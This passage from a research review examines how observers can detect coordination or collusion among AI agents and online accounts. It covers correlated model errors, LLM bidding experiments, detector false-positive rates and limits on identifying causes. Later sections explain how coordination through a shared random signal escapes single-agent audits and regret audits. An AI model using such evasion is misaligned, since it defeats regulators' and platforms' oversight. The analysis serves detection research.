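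Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When the employers used language models to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a good applicant rejected by all 20 employers could suspect a blacklist.

### Forecasting errors and the shared outcome

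In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested models from three developers (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all at a temperature of 0.1. Each model estimated the probability of a yes, and Spiro defined its error as that probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors, and 0.78 after excluding 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the models function as "a single oracle with noise".

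The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose two programs ignore the questions and pick random numbers between 0 and 1, and half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each program's forecasts have a variance of 1/12. The correlation between their errors is therefore

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75,

although the programs are completely independent. Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters' errors are usually between 0.1 and 0.3, but this comparison is fair only if researchers calculated the human errors in the same way from similar questions.

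An analyst could remove the problem by looking separately at events that happened and events that did not. The outcome is constant within each group, so the random programs' errors would be uncorrelated. If the models' errors were still correlated, the models would share something besides the outcome, though it might only be the same factual information.

The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes, but the study cannot separate them.

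### Estimates and the error that copies share

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) separated each model's own error from the randomness in its individual answers. They gave 15 openly available models 529 estimation questions about quantities that nobody could look up exactly, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Each model answered each question about 350 times.

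The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 cups has an error of +1 if the truth is 100. They split each error into three parts:

error = model's overall bias + model's extra error on this question + residual.

If a model's answers to the coffee question centre on 1,000 cups, all its copies share an error of about +1. A copy that answers 800 or 1,200 has a small residual of its own.

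The question-level part accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors. It was also similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.83 between two models' mean errors per question. The true answer enters every error here too, and all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which raises the correlation. After removing that trend and limiting the influence of extreme questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič still found correlations between 0.60 and 0.69. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families, whereas Kim and colleagues found that they were on multiple-choice questions.

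It is uncertain why the models make the same errors. They may have learned the same wrong facts from similar text, or the wording of some questions may mislead them all. Wrong entries in the answer key explain little of the overlap, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious entries hardly changed it.

The researchers collected answers from copies of the same model before any communication, then subtracted the average answer for each question and run. The correlation between what remained of two teammates' answers was close to zero, between −0.010 and +0.032 depending on the model, as it should be when each copy is sampled separately.

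The result depended on subtracting each run's average as well as each question's. Some runs used a different version of the prompt, which shifted all the answers in a team together. When the researchers subtracted only the question's average, the correlation reached 0.65 for one model. An observer who didn't know about the prompt change could easily have mistaken that correlation for a sign of communication.

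Because copies share so much of their error, adding more of them helps very little. With a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model, 30 copies are worth

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1

independent agents. Averaging 30 answers reduced a typical model's error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased as well as independent on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

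Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the agents revise their answers after seeing their teammates'. In one version of the experiment, the typical spread within a team fell from 0.22 to 0.05 powers of ten. When each agent revised its own answer without seeing the others, the spread rose to 0.43, so contact must have caused the convergence. But contact hardly changed the question-level error. A shared model affects where the answers centre, and contact affects how tightly they cluster. An observer who knew how widely a model's independent answers usually spread could therefore look for teams whose answers were closer together than that.

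All this evidence comes from models of at most 72 billion parameters with extended reasoning switched off. Larger reasoning models might make fewer of these errors or different ones.

### Bids with no right answer

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* reports an experiment in which language models bid in simulated auctions, where the highest bidder wins. The researchers took 20 models from 19 developers and gave each model three different prompts, as if three firms had deployed it. The resulting 60 agents exchanged no messages. They bid on 200 orders at each of five temperatures. Each order had six public features, including its size and urgency.

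The researchers calculated residual correlations for three imaginary auditors, who differed in how much they could see and how flexibly they predicted each agent's bids. At a temperature of 0.3, the average correlations were as follows.

| What the auditor subtracts | Same model, different prompts | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line effects of two features | +0.110 | +0.023 |
| Straight-line effects of all six features | +0.059 | 0.000 |
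| Curved and combined effects of all six, checked on orders not used for fitting | +0.053 | +0.0001 |

An auditor who saw only two of the six features would find a slight link between different models. That link disappears when the auditor accounts for all six, so the models were only reacting to the same public information. The link between deployments of one model shrinks but remains, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.030 to 0.078.

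A correlation of 0.053 is small. Over 200 rounds, the correlation between two independent agents would typically differ from zero by about 0.07 through chance alone. An observer would need roughly 2,800 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation this weak in a single pair. The 0.053 figure is also an average, and the correlation ranged from −0.05 to +0.17 depending on the developer.

The correlation between deployments of one model also varied with temperature. For the best-informed auditor, it was 0.070 at a temperature of 0, 0.053 at 0.3, 0.009 at 0.6, and slightly below zero at 1.0 and 1.4. The confidence interval excluded zero only at 0.3, so the main result rests on one of the five settings. The downward trend is better supported (p = 0.002), and the researchers suggest that regulators could require higher temperatures to weaken such correlations.

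Higher temperatures may hide the shared tendency without removing it, though. The spread of bids rose from 10.1 at the lowest temperature to 18.1 at the highest. If these figures are standard deviations, the extra noise alone would reduce the two-feature auditor's correlation from 0.147 to about 0.05, close to the measured 0.028. Similarly, when Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models on the estimation questions, individual answers became about four times as spread out, but the error of the team average changed by about 1% at most.

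### Why forecasts and bids give different pictures

Spiro found an error correlation of 0.77 between models from different developers, and the bidding study found almost none. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* attributes the difference to the task. A forecasting question has a true answer that all competent models approach, whereas in bidding each model is free to follow its own strategy.

That plausibly explains why models' answers agree, but approaching the truth would not by itself make their errors agree. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers subtracted. Spiro subtracted the outcome from every forecast, which added the same number to every model's error. The bidding researchers subtracted each agent's predicted response to public information, which removed something the agents shared. In the estimation study, copies' errors are strongly correlated across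 questions, but the correlation almost vanishes once the analyst subtracts the copies' average answer to each question.

The small correlation that remained between deployments of one model in the auctions may also come from the deployments responding to each order in a shared way that the auditor's formula couldn't capture. An auditor who knew the model and each firm's prompt could run every deployment many times on the same order and subtract its average bid from its actual bid. If the agents had no contact, the remaining differences should be independent.

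### Conventions that nobody planned

Agents can also become alike by reacting to one another, without anyone choosing the result. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed this with a naming game. A program repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could remember its last five encounters, but its prompt did not mention a wider population or offer a reward for group-wide agreement.

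With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using the same letter within 15 rounds. The fourth and oldest model took longer. In a version with only two letters, an agent that matched its first partner almost always kept its letter (99.4% of the time for one model), and an agent that did not match almost always switched (97.3%). A letter with a small lead produces more matches, so more agents keep it and the lead grows.

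Groups settled on some letters more often than others even when individual agents had no initial preference. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that this bias grows with the number of agents. They recorded how four models responded to every possible memory in a two-word game, then used those responses to simulate large populations. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, individual agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

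Each of these populations contained copies of one model. In a university article about the study, Quadir reports that the researchers see mixed populations and realistic networks as the next step.

Agents may conform even without a reward for matching. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents the opinions of everyone else in their group and asked which of two opinions they supported. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. For nearly all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed the same kind of curve:

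P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here m is the share of the group that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second, h is the model's own leaning and β is how strongly it follows the majority. Suppose β is 1.5 and h is 0.1. An agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 57% of the time. If 45 of 50 agents support the second, an agent chooses the first only 11% of the time. A large majority for the second opinion can therefore last a long time, even though every agent leans slightly towards the first.

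When agents converge in these ways, one agent's choice changes what others choose later, so they are not independent. But they have no common plan, and in the naming game they have no information that a group exists. They are coordinated because they adjust to each other, but they aren't necessarily colluding.

An observer who arrives after the agents have converged could miss the coordination. If every agent gives the same letter every time, the outputs don't vary, so their mutual information is zero. Independent agents that all preferred that letter from the start would produce the same outputs. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the full alphabet, populations always settled on A, which individual agents already strongly preferred.

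Comparing small, separate groups can help show whether agreement comes from interaction or individual preference. If several groups of the same model each settle on a different letter, individual preference is a poor explanation. But large groups may all reach the same letter through interaction, so their agreement would not show which was the cause.

The cause of the similar behavior may also have disappeared. In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them. By then the original agents had switched to that opinion, and they kept it. An observer would need records from before the removal to discover how this happened.

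## How often do detectors flag independent systems?

Most of the pairs a detector flags can be independent even if it flags very few of the independent pairs it checks, because coordinated pairs are usually rare. The number of pairs to check also grows with the square of the number of agents, so a low false positive rate can still produce many false flags.

### Fifty groups among ten thousand agents

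Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 agents, including 50 coordinated groups of 10. The agents form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. Each group contains 45 pairs, so 2,250 pairs are coordinated, or about one in 22,000. A test flags 90% of the coordinated pairs and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it also flags one uncoordinated pair in a thousand.

| | Pairs | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 2,250 | 2,025 |
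| Uncoordinated | 49,992,750 | about 50,000 |

Only 2,025 of about 52,000 flags are correct, a precision of about 4%. If a fraction π of all pairs is coordinated, and the test finds a share s of them with a false-positive rate f, then

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The test is still informative, because a flag raises the probability of coordination from one in 22,000 to about one in 26. But an investigator who spent ten minutes on each flagged pair would need more than 8,600 hours.

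Each agent belongs to 9,999 pairs, so an independent agent would receive about ten false flags on average. A platform that suspended every agent with at least one flag would suspend practically all of them.

Precision gets worse as the platform grows. With 20,000 agents and 100 groups, there are twice as many coordinated pairs but four times as many pairs in total, so precision falls to about 2%. For half of the flags to be correct on the original platform, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 25,000.

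### Legislators who resembled a propaganda campaign

The same arithmetic applies to detectors that judge whole communities. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) trained a classifier on ten influence campaigns that Twitter had exposed and four ordinary communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, security researchers and a random set of users. The researchers linked accounts that, for example, used the same hashtag within a minute of each other, and gave the classifier measurements of the resulting networks, such as their size and how many links each account had.

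The classifier's precision was about 98% on new activity from campaigns and communities in its training data. On unfamiliar ones, precision was 60% with three ordinary communities for every campaign and 28% with nine. The study's averages imply a false-positive rate of roughly 20% in both cases, so the drop from 60% to 28% comes mostly from the larger number of ordinary communities. With 999 ordinary communities per campaign, the same error rates would give a precision below 0.5%.

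Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook an ordinary community for a campaign. Three coincided with events that many legislators posted about at once: the 2019 State of the Union address, the US president's declaration of a national emergency that month, and Remembrance Sunday in Britain. A null model that included the political calendar might have prevented those errors. The researchers found no event to explain the other seven days, when there was relatively little coordinated activity of any kind.

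Nizzoli and colleagues cite this study on activists and fan communities, but Vargas and colleagues tested neither. They only argued that security researchers resemble sports fans because the members of each group share an interest. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) describes a community of protesters during the 2019 UK election that earlier methods would have found suspicious. Those methods would have cleared another community because its coordination was low, although its more coordinated members tended to spread more propaganda. The paper treats this correlation as a sign of malicious intent, but the correlation alone does not establish that.

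These flags had no consequences for the legislators or protesters, because the researchers were analysing past tweets and could not suspend anyone. Their results indicate how often a platform might accuse the wrong people, but not how an accusation would affect them.

### The price of fewer false flags

An observer who runs many tests can demand stronger evidence from each. The simplest rule, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag among 49,995,000 pairs below 5%, the observer would flag only pairs with a p-value below about one in a billion.

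With the Bonferroni correction, the test misses most coordinated pairs. Suppose the test statistic follows a normal distribution with the same spread for coordinated and uncoordinated pairs. A false-positive rate of 0.1% puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average for uncoordinated pairs. Since the test finds 90% of coordinated pairs at that threshold, their average must be 4.37 standard deviations above the uncoordinated average. The correction raises the threshold to 6.00 standard deviations, which only about 5% of coordinated pairs exceed.

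A less strict alternative controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false. The observer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p_k ≤ kq / m,

where k is its place in the list, m is the number of tests and q is the acceptable share of false flags. The observer then flags every pair up to that place.

| Rule | Coordinated pairs found | Expected false flags | Precision |
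|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 2,025 | about 50,000 | 4% |
| False discovery rate of 10% | about 915 | about 100 | 90% |
| Bonferroni correction at 5% | about 115 | 0.05 | nearly 100% |

With about 2.8 times as much data on each pair, the Bonferroni rule would again find 90% of the coordinated pairs. But a permutation test would then need about a billion rearrangements of each pair's records.

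### Ten agents are not 45 pieces of evidence

Looking for coordinated groups rather than pairs seems to be an easier way to avoid false flags. In a coordinated group of ten, about 40 of the 45 pairs would be flagged, whereas ten independent agents would have an average of 0.045 flagged pairs. If false flags fell on pairs independently, a dense cluster of flags would be overwhelming evidence of coordination.

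When two pairs include the same agent, that agent's habits affect both comparisons. Suppose ten unconnected accounts each post just after the hourly news bulletin. All 45 pairs will look synchronised because of that one habit. If account A's timing resembles B's and B's resembles C's, A's probably resembles C's too, so the third match adds little evidence beyond the first two.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, examined how strongly a dense cluster of accounts indicates coordination. They used data on 26 known influence operations mixed with control accounts of ordinary users who had posted with the same hashtags on the same dates. Their networks linked accounts that had, for example, shared the same web address or replied to the same post. The largest network had 90 million pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured the delay between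 one account's action and the other's, and compared it with four null models.

They then searched each network for an unusually dense group. To check whether the group was denser than chance would produce, they shuffled the strengths of the links and searched again. The group passed this test in 181 to 192 of 199 networks, depending on the null model. But only 84 to 143 networks had a dense group that contained significantly more of the operation's accounts than a random group of the same size.

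The shuffle scatters the strong links across the network, so it breaks up clusters of ordinary users along with coordinated ones. A significant result therefore shows that strong links occur together, which either coordination or shared habits can cause.

Combining different kinds of behaviour did not solve the problem. In theory, if an operation coordinates equally strongly in M independent kinds of action, combining them lets an observer detect a signal √M times weaker. In practice, a typical pair of accounts had only one or two of the seven kinds in common. When Iannucci and colleagues combined all seven and told their algorithm how many accounts to look for, its median precision was between 4% and 22%, depending on the null model. The groups it found were more strongly linked than the real operations.

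*Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) acknowledges that undiscovered campaigns can make measured precision too low. But a great many control accounts would have to belong to undiscovered campaigns to explain a precision of 4%.

Iannucci and colleagues found that null models that allowed for daily habits or an item's popularity made fewer ordinary accounts look synchronised, but also hid some of the real coordination. The null model that was best at recovering operations preserved only each account's period of activity, and it made many ordinary pairs look synchronised. The researchers suspect that it did well partly because the dataset included at most 100 posts from each control account on the relevant dates, which may have made the controls unusually easy to tell from the operations.

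### What more data can and cannot fix

Suppose an observer correlates the residuals of M agents over N rounds. Two independent agents will rarely have a correlation of exactly zero, but chance correlations have a standard deviation of only about 1/√N. The probability that one of them lies more than z standard deviations from zero is at most 2e^(−z²/2). There are about M²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair goes that far is at most M²e^(−z²/2). Setting this equal to the acceptable error rate α gives the threshold

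√(2 log(M²/α) / N),

where log is the natural logarithm. For 100 agents, 1,000 rounds and α = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.16. A pair whose true correlation is exactly at the threshold will exceed it about half the time.

More rounds lower the threshold considerably, to 0.016 with 100,000 rounds. Adding agents matters less than one might expect. With 10,000 agents and 1,000 rounds, the threshold is 0.21.

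This threshold limits false flags only when agents are truly independent. Agents that aren't coordinating can still produce similar outputs for innocent reasons, such as a shared supplier or habit. *Ambient dependence* is the similarity already present among agents that are not suspected of coordination. If a typical innocent pair has a true correlation of 0.3, more data will only make the observer more certain of that figure. To keep false flags below 5%, the observer needs a threshold that fewer than 5% of innocent pairs exceed, and collecting more rounds does not lower it.

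A disputed finding about state propaganda shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among the campaigns of thirteen states. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, looked for the same thing but added ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. To judge whether an account paid unusual attention to another state's campaign, they calculated

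(share of the account's retweets or replies that went to the campaign) × (those retweets or replies / the campaign's original posts).

The researchers then checked whether propaganda accounts tended to score higher than ordinary users, and made similar comparisons for shared hashtags, links and text. The campaigns of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates seemed connected to Qatar's until the researchers compared them with ordinary users, which gave p-values of 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies.

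None of the 197 comparisons was significant. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.00025, but the lowest that Pantè and colleagues list is 0.39, which is not significant even without the correction. The claim failed because ordinary users behaved similarly. The study does not rule out cooperation between states, especially for the smallest campaigns, such as Qatar's with 29 accounts and Bangladesh's with 11.

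### Ambient dependence in Ethereum auctions

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, which also reported the bidding experiment with language models, measured ambient dependence in a real market. On the Ethereum blockchain, firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added next. The bids are public and each builder has a lasting identity. The researchers collected 77,684 bids by 39 builders over 24 days. They don't claim that the builders used language models.

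The researchers correlated the residuals of the builders' bids for the 55 pairs of builders that had bid in at least 3,000 of the same auctions. They then repeated the calculation with fewer auctions from the same pairs.

| Auctions per pair | Correlation that 5% of real pairs exceed | The same after shuffling the bids |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
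| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

Sampling error almost disappeared, while the correlations between real builders hardly changed.

Many of these correlations arose because one operator ran several identities, which is lawful. After the researchers removed the pairs that public labels assigned to a single operator, 5% of the remaining pairs still had correlations above 0.81. Removing pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time lowered the 0.81 cutoff to 0.50. A screen with a false-positive rate of 5% would therefore need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. A screen would need a threshold above 0.97 to avoid flagging any pair in the uncleaned data.

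The researchers describe this range as 20 to 32 times the threshold for sampling error, but that comparison assumes 20,000 rounds, and the data covered only 5,408 auctions. Shuffling the actual bids gave a higher threshold of 0.088, and the range is still about six to nine times that.

Both ends of the range are uncertain. Labels covered only nine of the 39 builders in the 24-day data, so some pairs counted as independent may have shared an operator or colluded, which would make 0.81 too high. The timing filter is based on the assumption that builders who submit together share infrastructure, so 0.50 is too low if some of them were competitors.

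The researchers considered three ways to lower the threshold.

- *Grouping identities by operator* lowered it only from 0.916 to 0.905 in one analysis.
- *Removing common movements* meant subtracting the five strongest patterns in the bids, which together accounted for 86% of the variance. The threshold fell only to 0.825, while the corresponding figure for shuffled bids doubled from 0.11 to 0.23, so the test became noisier.
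- *Collecting more data* reduced sampling error but left ambient dependence almost unchanged.

The bidders that looked most suspicious were pairs of identities run by the same operator. Five such pairs had correlations as high as 0.992 and rarely took the top bid from each other. Two conspirators would be expected to behave the same way, so a screen for collusion would flag these lawful pairs first.

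Real collusion can also go undetected when the threshold is high. The researchers estimate that five builders whose bids had a correlation of 0.50 could take 4.6% of the sellers' revenue without exceeding the threshold.

### Counting decision-makers

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* proposes that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market, because bids alone could not distinguish a conspiracy from one operator using several names. Two identities that always bid alike would count as one bidder, whether they share an owner or a secret agreement.

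The researchers measured the effect with the *Herfindahl index*, which adds up the squares of the bidders' shares. Four equal bidders would score 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and 1 divided by the index gives the number of equal bidders that would have the same score. The shares measure how often each bidder had the highest bid, because the data did not include which bidders' blocks the sellers accepted.

| How the researchers counted bidders | Bidders | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
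|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15.3 |
| Grouped by operator labels | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Grouped by labels and similar bids | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

A market that appears as competitive as one with 15 equal bidders may be only as competitive as one with about four. Most of this drop comes from the labels, which identify owners without a statistical test. But the labels covered only 24 of the 48 builders in the labelled data, and one of the two label sets could not cover a builder that had never won. All these results come from a single day.

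Bid similarity can fill gaps in the labels, but not reliably. A cut-off of 0.80 matched 23 of the 24 pairs known to share an operator, but also 5.4% of the other pairs. Forty-eight builders form 1,128 pairs, so that rate would produce about 60 apparent mistakes alongside the 23 correct matches. Some of those 60 pairs may share an operator that the labels missed.

The 24 known pairs came from only six operators, so they aren't all independent. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a pair with a shared operator has a higher correlation than another pair, and estimated it at 95%. When they accounted for the small number of operators, the confidence interval was 75% to 99%.

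Without labels, the count also depended on arbitrary choices. Changing only the order in which the program resolved ties moved the increase in the Herfindahl index from 63% to 189%. At a cut-off of 0.90, the program split one operator's five identities and merged two separately labelled operators that together had 17.5% of the top bids.

Ambient dependence therefore affects counting too, because two real competitors that bid alike may still be counted as one. A regulator that used the count to judge market concentration would then overstate it, but would not have to accuse either firm of conspiring.

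## Which kinds of coordination can output data not reveal?

Longer records and better null models prevent many mistakes, but they cannot help when the outputs would look the same with and without coordination. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), which looks for groups of cooperating agents in models' internal states, warns that monitoring behaviour alone is often insufficient. How much an observer misses depends on which outputs are available. An auditor who reads one agent's bids can miss a pattern that is obvious when two agents' bids are compared. Even someone who has every public output may be unable to tell copying from a shared script, and the agents' messages may look ordinary.

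### Tests that read one agent at a time

Suppose two programs bid in a series of auctions for returned kettles. The highest bid wins, and the seller receives that amount. Each program is equally likely to bid any amount between $0 and $100.

| Relation between the two bids | Average bid of each program | Average winning bid |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | $50 | $50 |
| Independent | $50 | $66.67 |
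| Opposed (one program bids $100 minus the other's bid) | $50 | $75 |

When the two bids are always equal, the winning bid is the common bid, and its average is 1/2 of the range. When they are independent, the chance that both fall below a fraction x of the range is x², which gives an average winning bid of 2/3 of the range. When they are opposed, the higher bid is always in the top half of the range, and its average is 3/4 of the range.

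In an example from *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, two programs that bid alike cost the seller a quarter of its revenue, although neither bids less on average than an independent program would. The paper uses the example to argue against the intuition that colluders should take turns bidding aggressively, because taking turns raises the average winning bid if each program keeps the same spread of bids. Human cartels that take turns profit because their designated losers stop bidding seriously, which changes the losers' own records.

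The same study proves in one line that an auditor who reads a single program's bids cannot detect this kind of coordination. Suppose the programs coordinate through a shared signal that changes at random each round. Each program's own record then has exactly the same probability distribution as it would under independence, so any test of that record gives each verdict with the same probability in both cases:

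P(flag | coordinated) = P(flag | independent) = α,

where α is the test's false-positive rate. If α is 5%, the test flags a coordinated program 5% of the time, whether it has a hundred rounds of data or a million.

The researchers checked this in simulated markets of eight bidders, two of them coordinating. They calculated six statistics from one bidder's residuals, including measures of distribution shape and patterns over time. Together, these flagged perfectly coordinated bidders 2% of the time after 20,000 rounds, below the permitted false-positive rate of 5% because the Bonferroni correction is conservative. A test that compared pairs of bidders on the same data detected the coordination every time. A regulator that audits firms separately could therefore find the dependence by comparing two files it already has, although the comparison would also flag lawful pairs, such as the Ethereum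 identities that share an operator.

### What the proof assumes

The shared signal must be new each round. If it changes slowly, each program's bids tend to stay high or low for a while, and a single record can show that. In the simulations, a signal whose successive values had a correlation of 0.5 produced a correlation of 0.40 between a bidder's successive residuals. The study treats such a pattern as evidence of a persistent common signal. But a bidder's own budget or stock level can also change slowly, so the pattern alone would not show that anyone else was involved.

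The coordination stays hidden only if the record also leaves out who won. Suppose the two programs in the example have opposed bids. When one bids $60, its rival bids $40, so the $60 bid always wins. Against an independent rival, it would win only 60% of the time. An auditor who knew the results of one program's auctions would soon notice the difference, because the results contain information about the rival's bids.

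Coordination of this kind may also reduce the programs' profit. Suppose the kettles are worth $100 to each of the two programs and a third bidder always offers $90. Independent programs beat that offer in 19% of auctions, but programs that always bid the same amount beat it in only 10%. Matching their bids cuts the programs' joint profit from $0.93 to $0.50 per auction and the seller's average revenue from $90.97 to $90.50. But coordinated bidders gained in every simulation the researchers ran in which all the bidders' offers varied unpredictably. The Ethereum auctions had plenty of such variation, since public information left about 45% of the variance between builders' bids unexplained.

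The study overstates how much existing research its proof undermines. It says that every empirical detection method its researchers know of in work on algorithmic collusion compares one agent's prices with a competitive benchmark, and therefore cannot detect collusion. But the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues trained charged more than competitive sellers would, and such a comparison can find that difference. The study also acknowledges that some collusion is detectable, since Chassang and colleagues' test for missing close bids works on data from every bidder. The proof covers only coordination that leaves each agent's own behaviour unchanged, and it is not yet clear how often real agents coordinate that way for profit. The residual correlation between language-model bidders that shared a base model was 0.053, far below the 0.9 that the researchers used to calculate profits.

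### Why a regret audit can miss it too

A regret audit measures how much more an agent could have earned with different bids. This amount depends on rivals' bids, so the one-line proof does not apply. Coordinated bidders forgo some profit, but the study finds that honest bidders with equally variable bids forgo more.

Random swings in bids can reduce coordinated bidders' profits less than independent bidders' profits. Suppose a swing adds $2 to an independent bidder's offer. Its rivals' bids have not changed, so its offer is $2 too high. If the same swing adds $2 to both bids of a coordinated pair, each bidder's best response to the other's higher bid is to raise its own by $1, so each offer is only $1 too high. The lost profit grows roughly with the square of the error, so coordinated bidders lose about a quarter as much. In one set of simulations, independent bidders could have gained 0.0193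 per auction by adjusting their bids, compared with 0.0047 for almost perfectly coordinated bidders.

An audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would therefore also pass the coordinated ones. This held in every case the researchers simulated, but they have not proved it in general. The result also depends on why honest bids vary. If they vary because each firm responds sensibly to its own private costs, honest bidders will have very little regret, and an auditor could set a regret limit strict enough to catch the coordinated pair.

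### Two accounts that always match

An observer with both agents' records can detect that their outputs are related but may be unable to tell why. Suppose two accounts vote on kettle reviews. Each votes "helpful" half the time, and the two always agree. Both may be following the same random signal, the first may be choosing at random and privately telling the second what to do, or the second may be copying the first's public votes. All three explanations give the same probability for each combination of votes, so those probabilities alone cannot distinguish them.

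Statisticians say that the explanation is not *identifiable* from these data, because different explanations produce the same distribution of observations. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, the economist Manski (2006) distinguishes this problem from sampling error, which limits what one can learn from a finite amount of data. An identification problem would remain even with unlimited data. He considers identification the more fundamental difficulty in social science.

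### Reichenbach's common cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to state exactly what a correlation reveals about causes, in a book that appeared in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains his answer. If events A and B happen together more often than independence would predict, then A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. In the last case, C must satisfy four conditions:

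- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The equations express conditional independence, which Reichenbach called *screening off*. The inequalities mean that C makes both events more likely.

His example is a touring theatre company whose two leading actors usually eat together. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on others. Each is then ill on 17% of nights overall. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%.

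Bad food explains the pattern over many nights, but on about 12% of the nights when both actors were ill, the food was fine and the illnesses coincided by chance. Similarly, an investigator who knew that two accounts often followed a script could not be certain that a particular pair of matching posts came from the script.

Under Reichenbach's principle, if two accounts always match, either one may influence the other, or they may share a common cause. Proving a common cause would not show whether the accounts were coordinated, because that cause could be an operator's script or something that involves no coordination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that a factor can also meet Reichenbach's four conditions for a common cause without causing anything. For example, if actors fell ill from bad food and a laboratory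 always reported correctly whether their food was bad, its reports would meet all four conditions without having made anyone ill.

The common cause principle has apparent exceptions. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so they are correlated despite having no known connection. One reply is that the principle applies to stable probabilities, which can't be estimated from records with a trend. Agents whose behavior drifts as they learn cause false alarms for the same reason. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply may exclude too much, since an actor who is ill one day is more likely to be ill the next.

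Correlations alone cannot refute the common cause principle, because one can always construct a mathematical model in which a hidden common cause accounts for them. An investigator can therefore always attribute correlated outputs to a secret script, and an accused operator to an innocent influence that nobody recorded. Either explanation needs independent evidence that the script or influence existed.

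A third account can sometimes help. Suppose Ana's and Cleo's posts are correlated but become independent once the observer controls for Ben's posts. Ben may be passing Ana's ideas to Cleo, passing Cleo's to Ana, or influencing both, and the pattern fits all three equally well. The opposite pattern, in which Ana's and Cleo's posts are independent until the observer controls for Ben's, is more informative. It can arise if Ben posts exactly when Ana or Cleo does, because if Ben has posted and Ana has not, Cleo must have. If no hidden cause affects more than one of the accounts, this pattern generally arises only when Ana and Cleo both influence Ben.

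### Manski's reflection problem

Economists face a similar difficulty when members of a group behave alike. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asks whether data on behaviour can show that individuals respond to their group's average behaviour. He calls this the reflection problem, because someone who knew nothing about optics could watch a person and a mirror image move together and not know which controlled the other, or whether something else moved both.

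Suppose each kettle seller sets its price by the rule

price = β × (average price in its city) + γ × (its own cost).

The number β measures how strongly sellers follow one another. If every seller in a city has the same cost c, they all charge the same price P, so P = βP + γc, which gives

P = γc / (1 − β).

An observer who compares cities finds that prices are always 1.2 times cost, so a kettle that costs the seller $20 sells for $24. Three very different kinds of seller would produce this result.

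| Response to other sellers (β) | Response to own cost (γ) | Price when the cost is $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | $24 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | $24 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | $24 |

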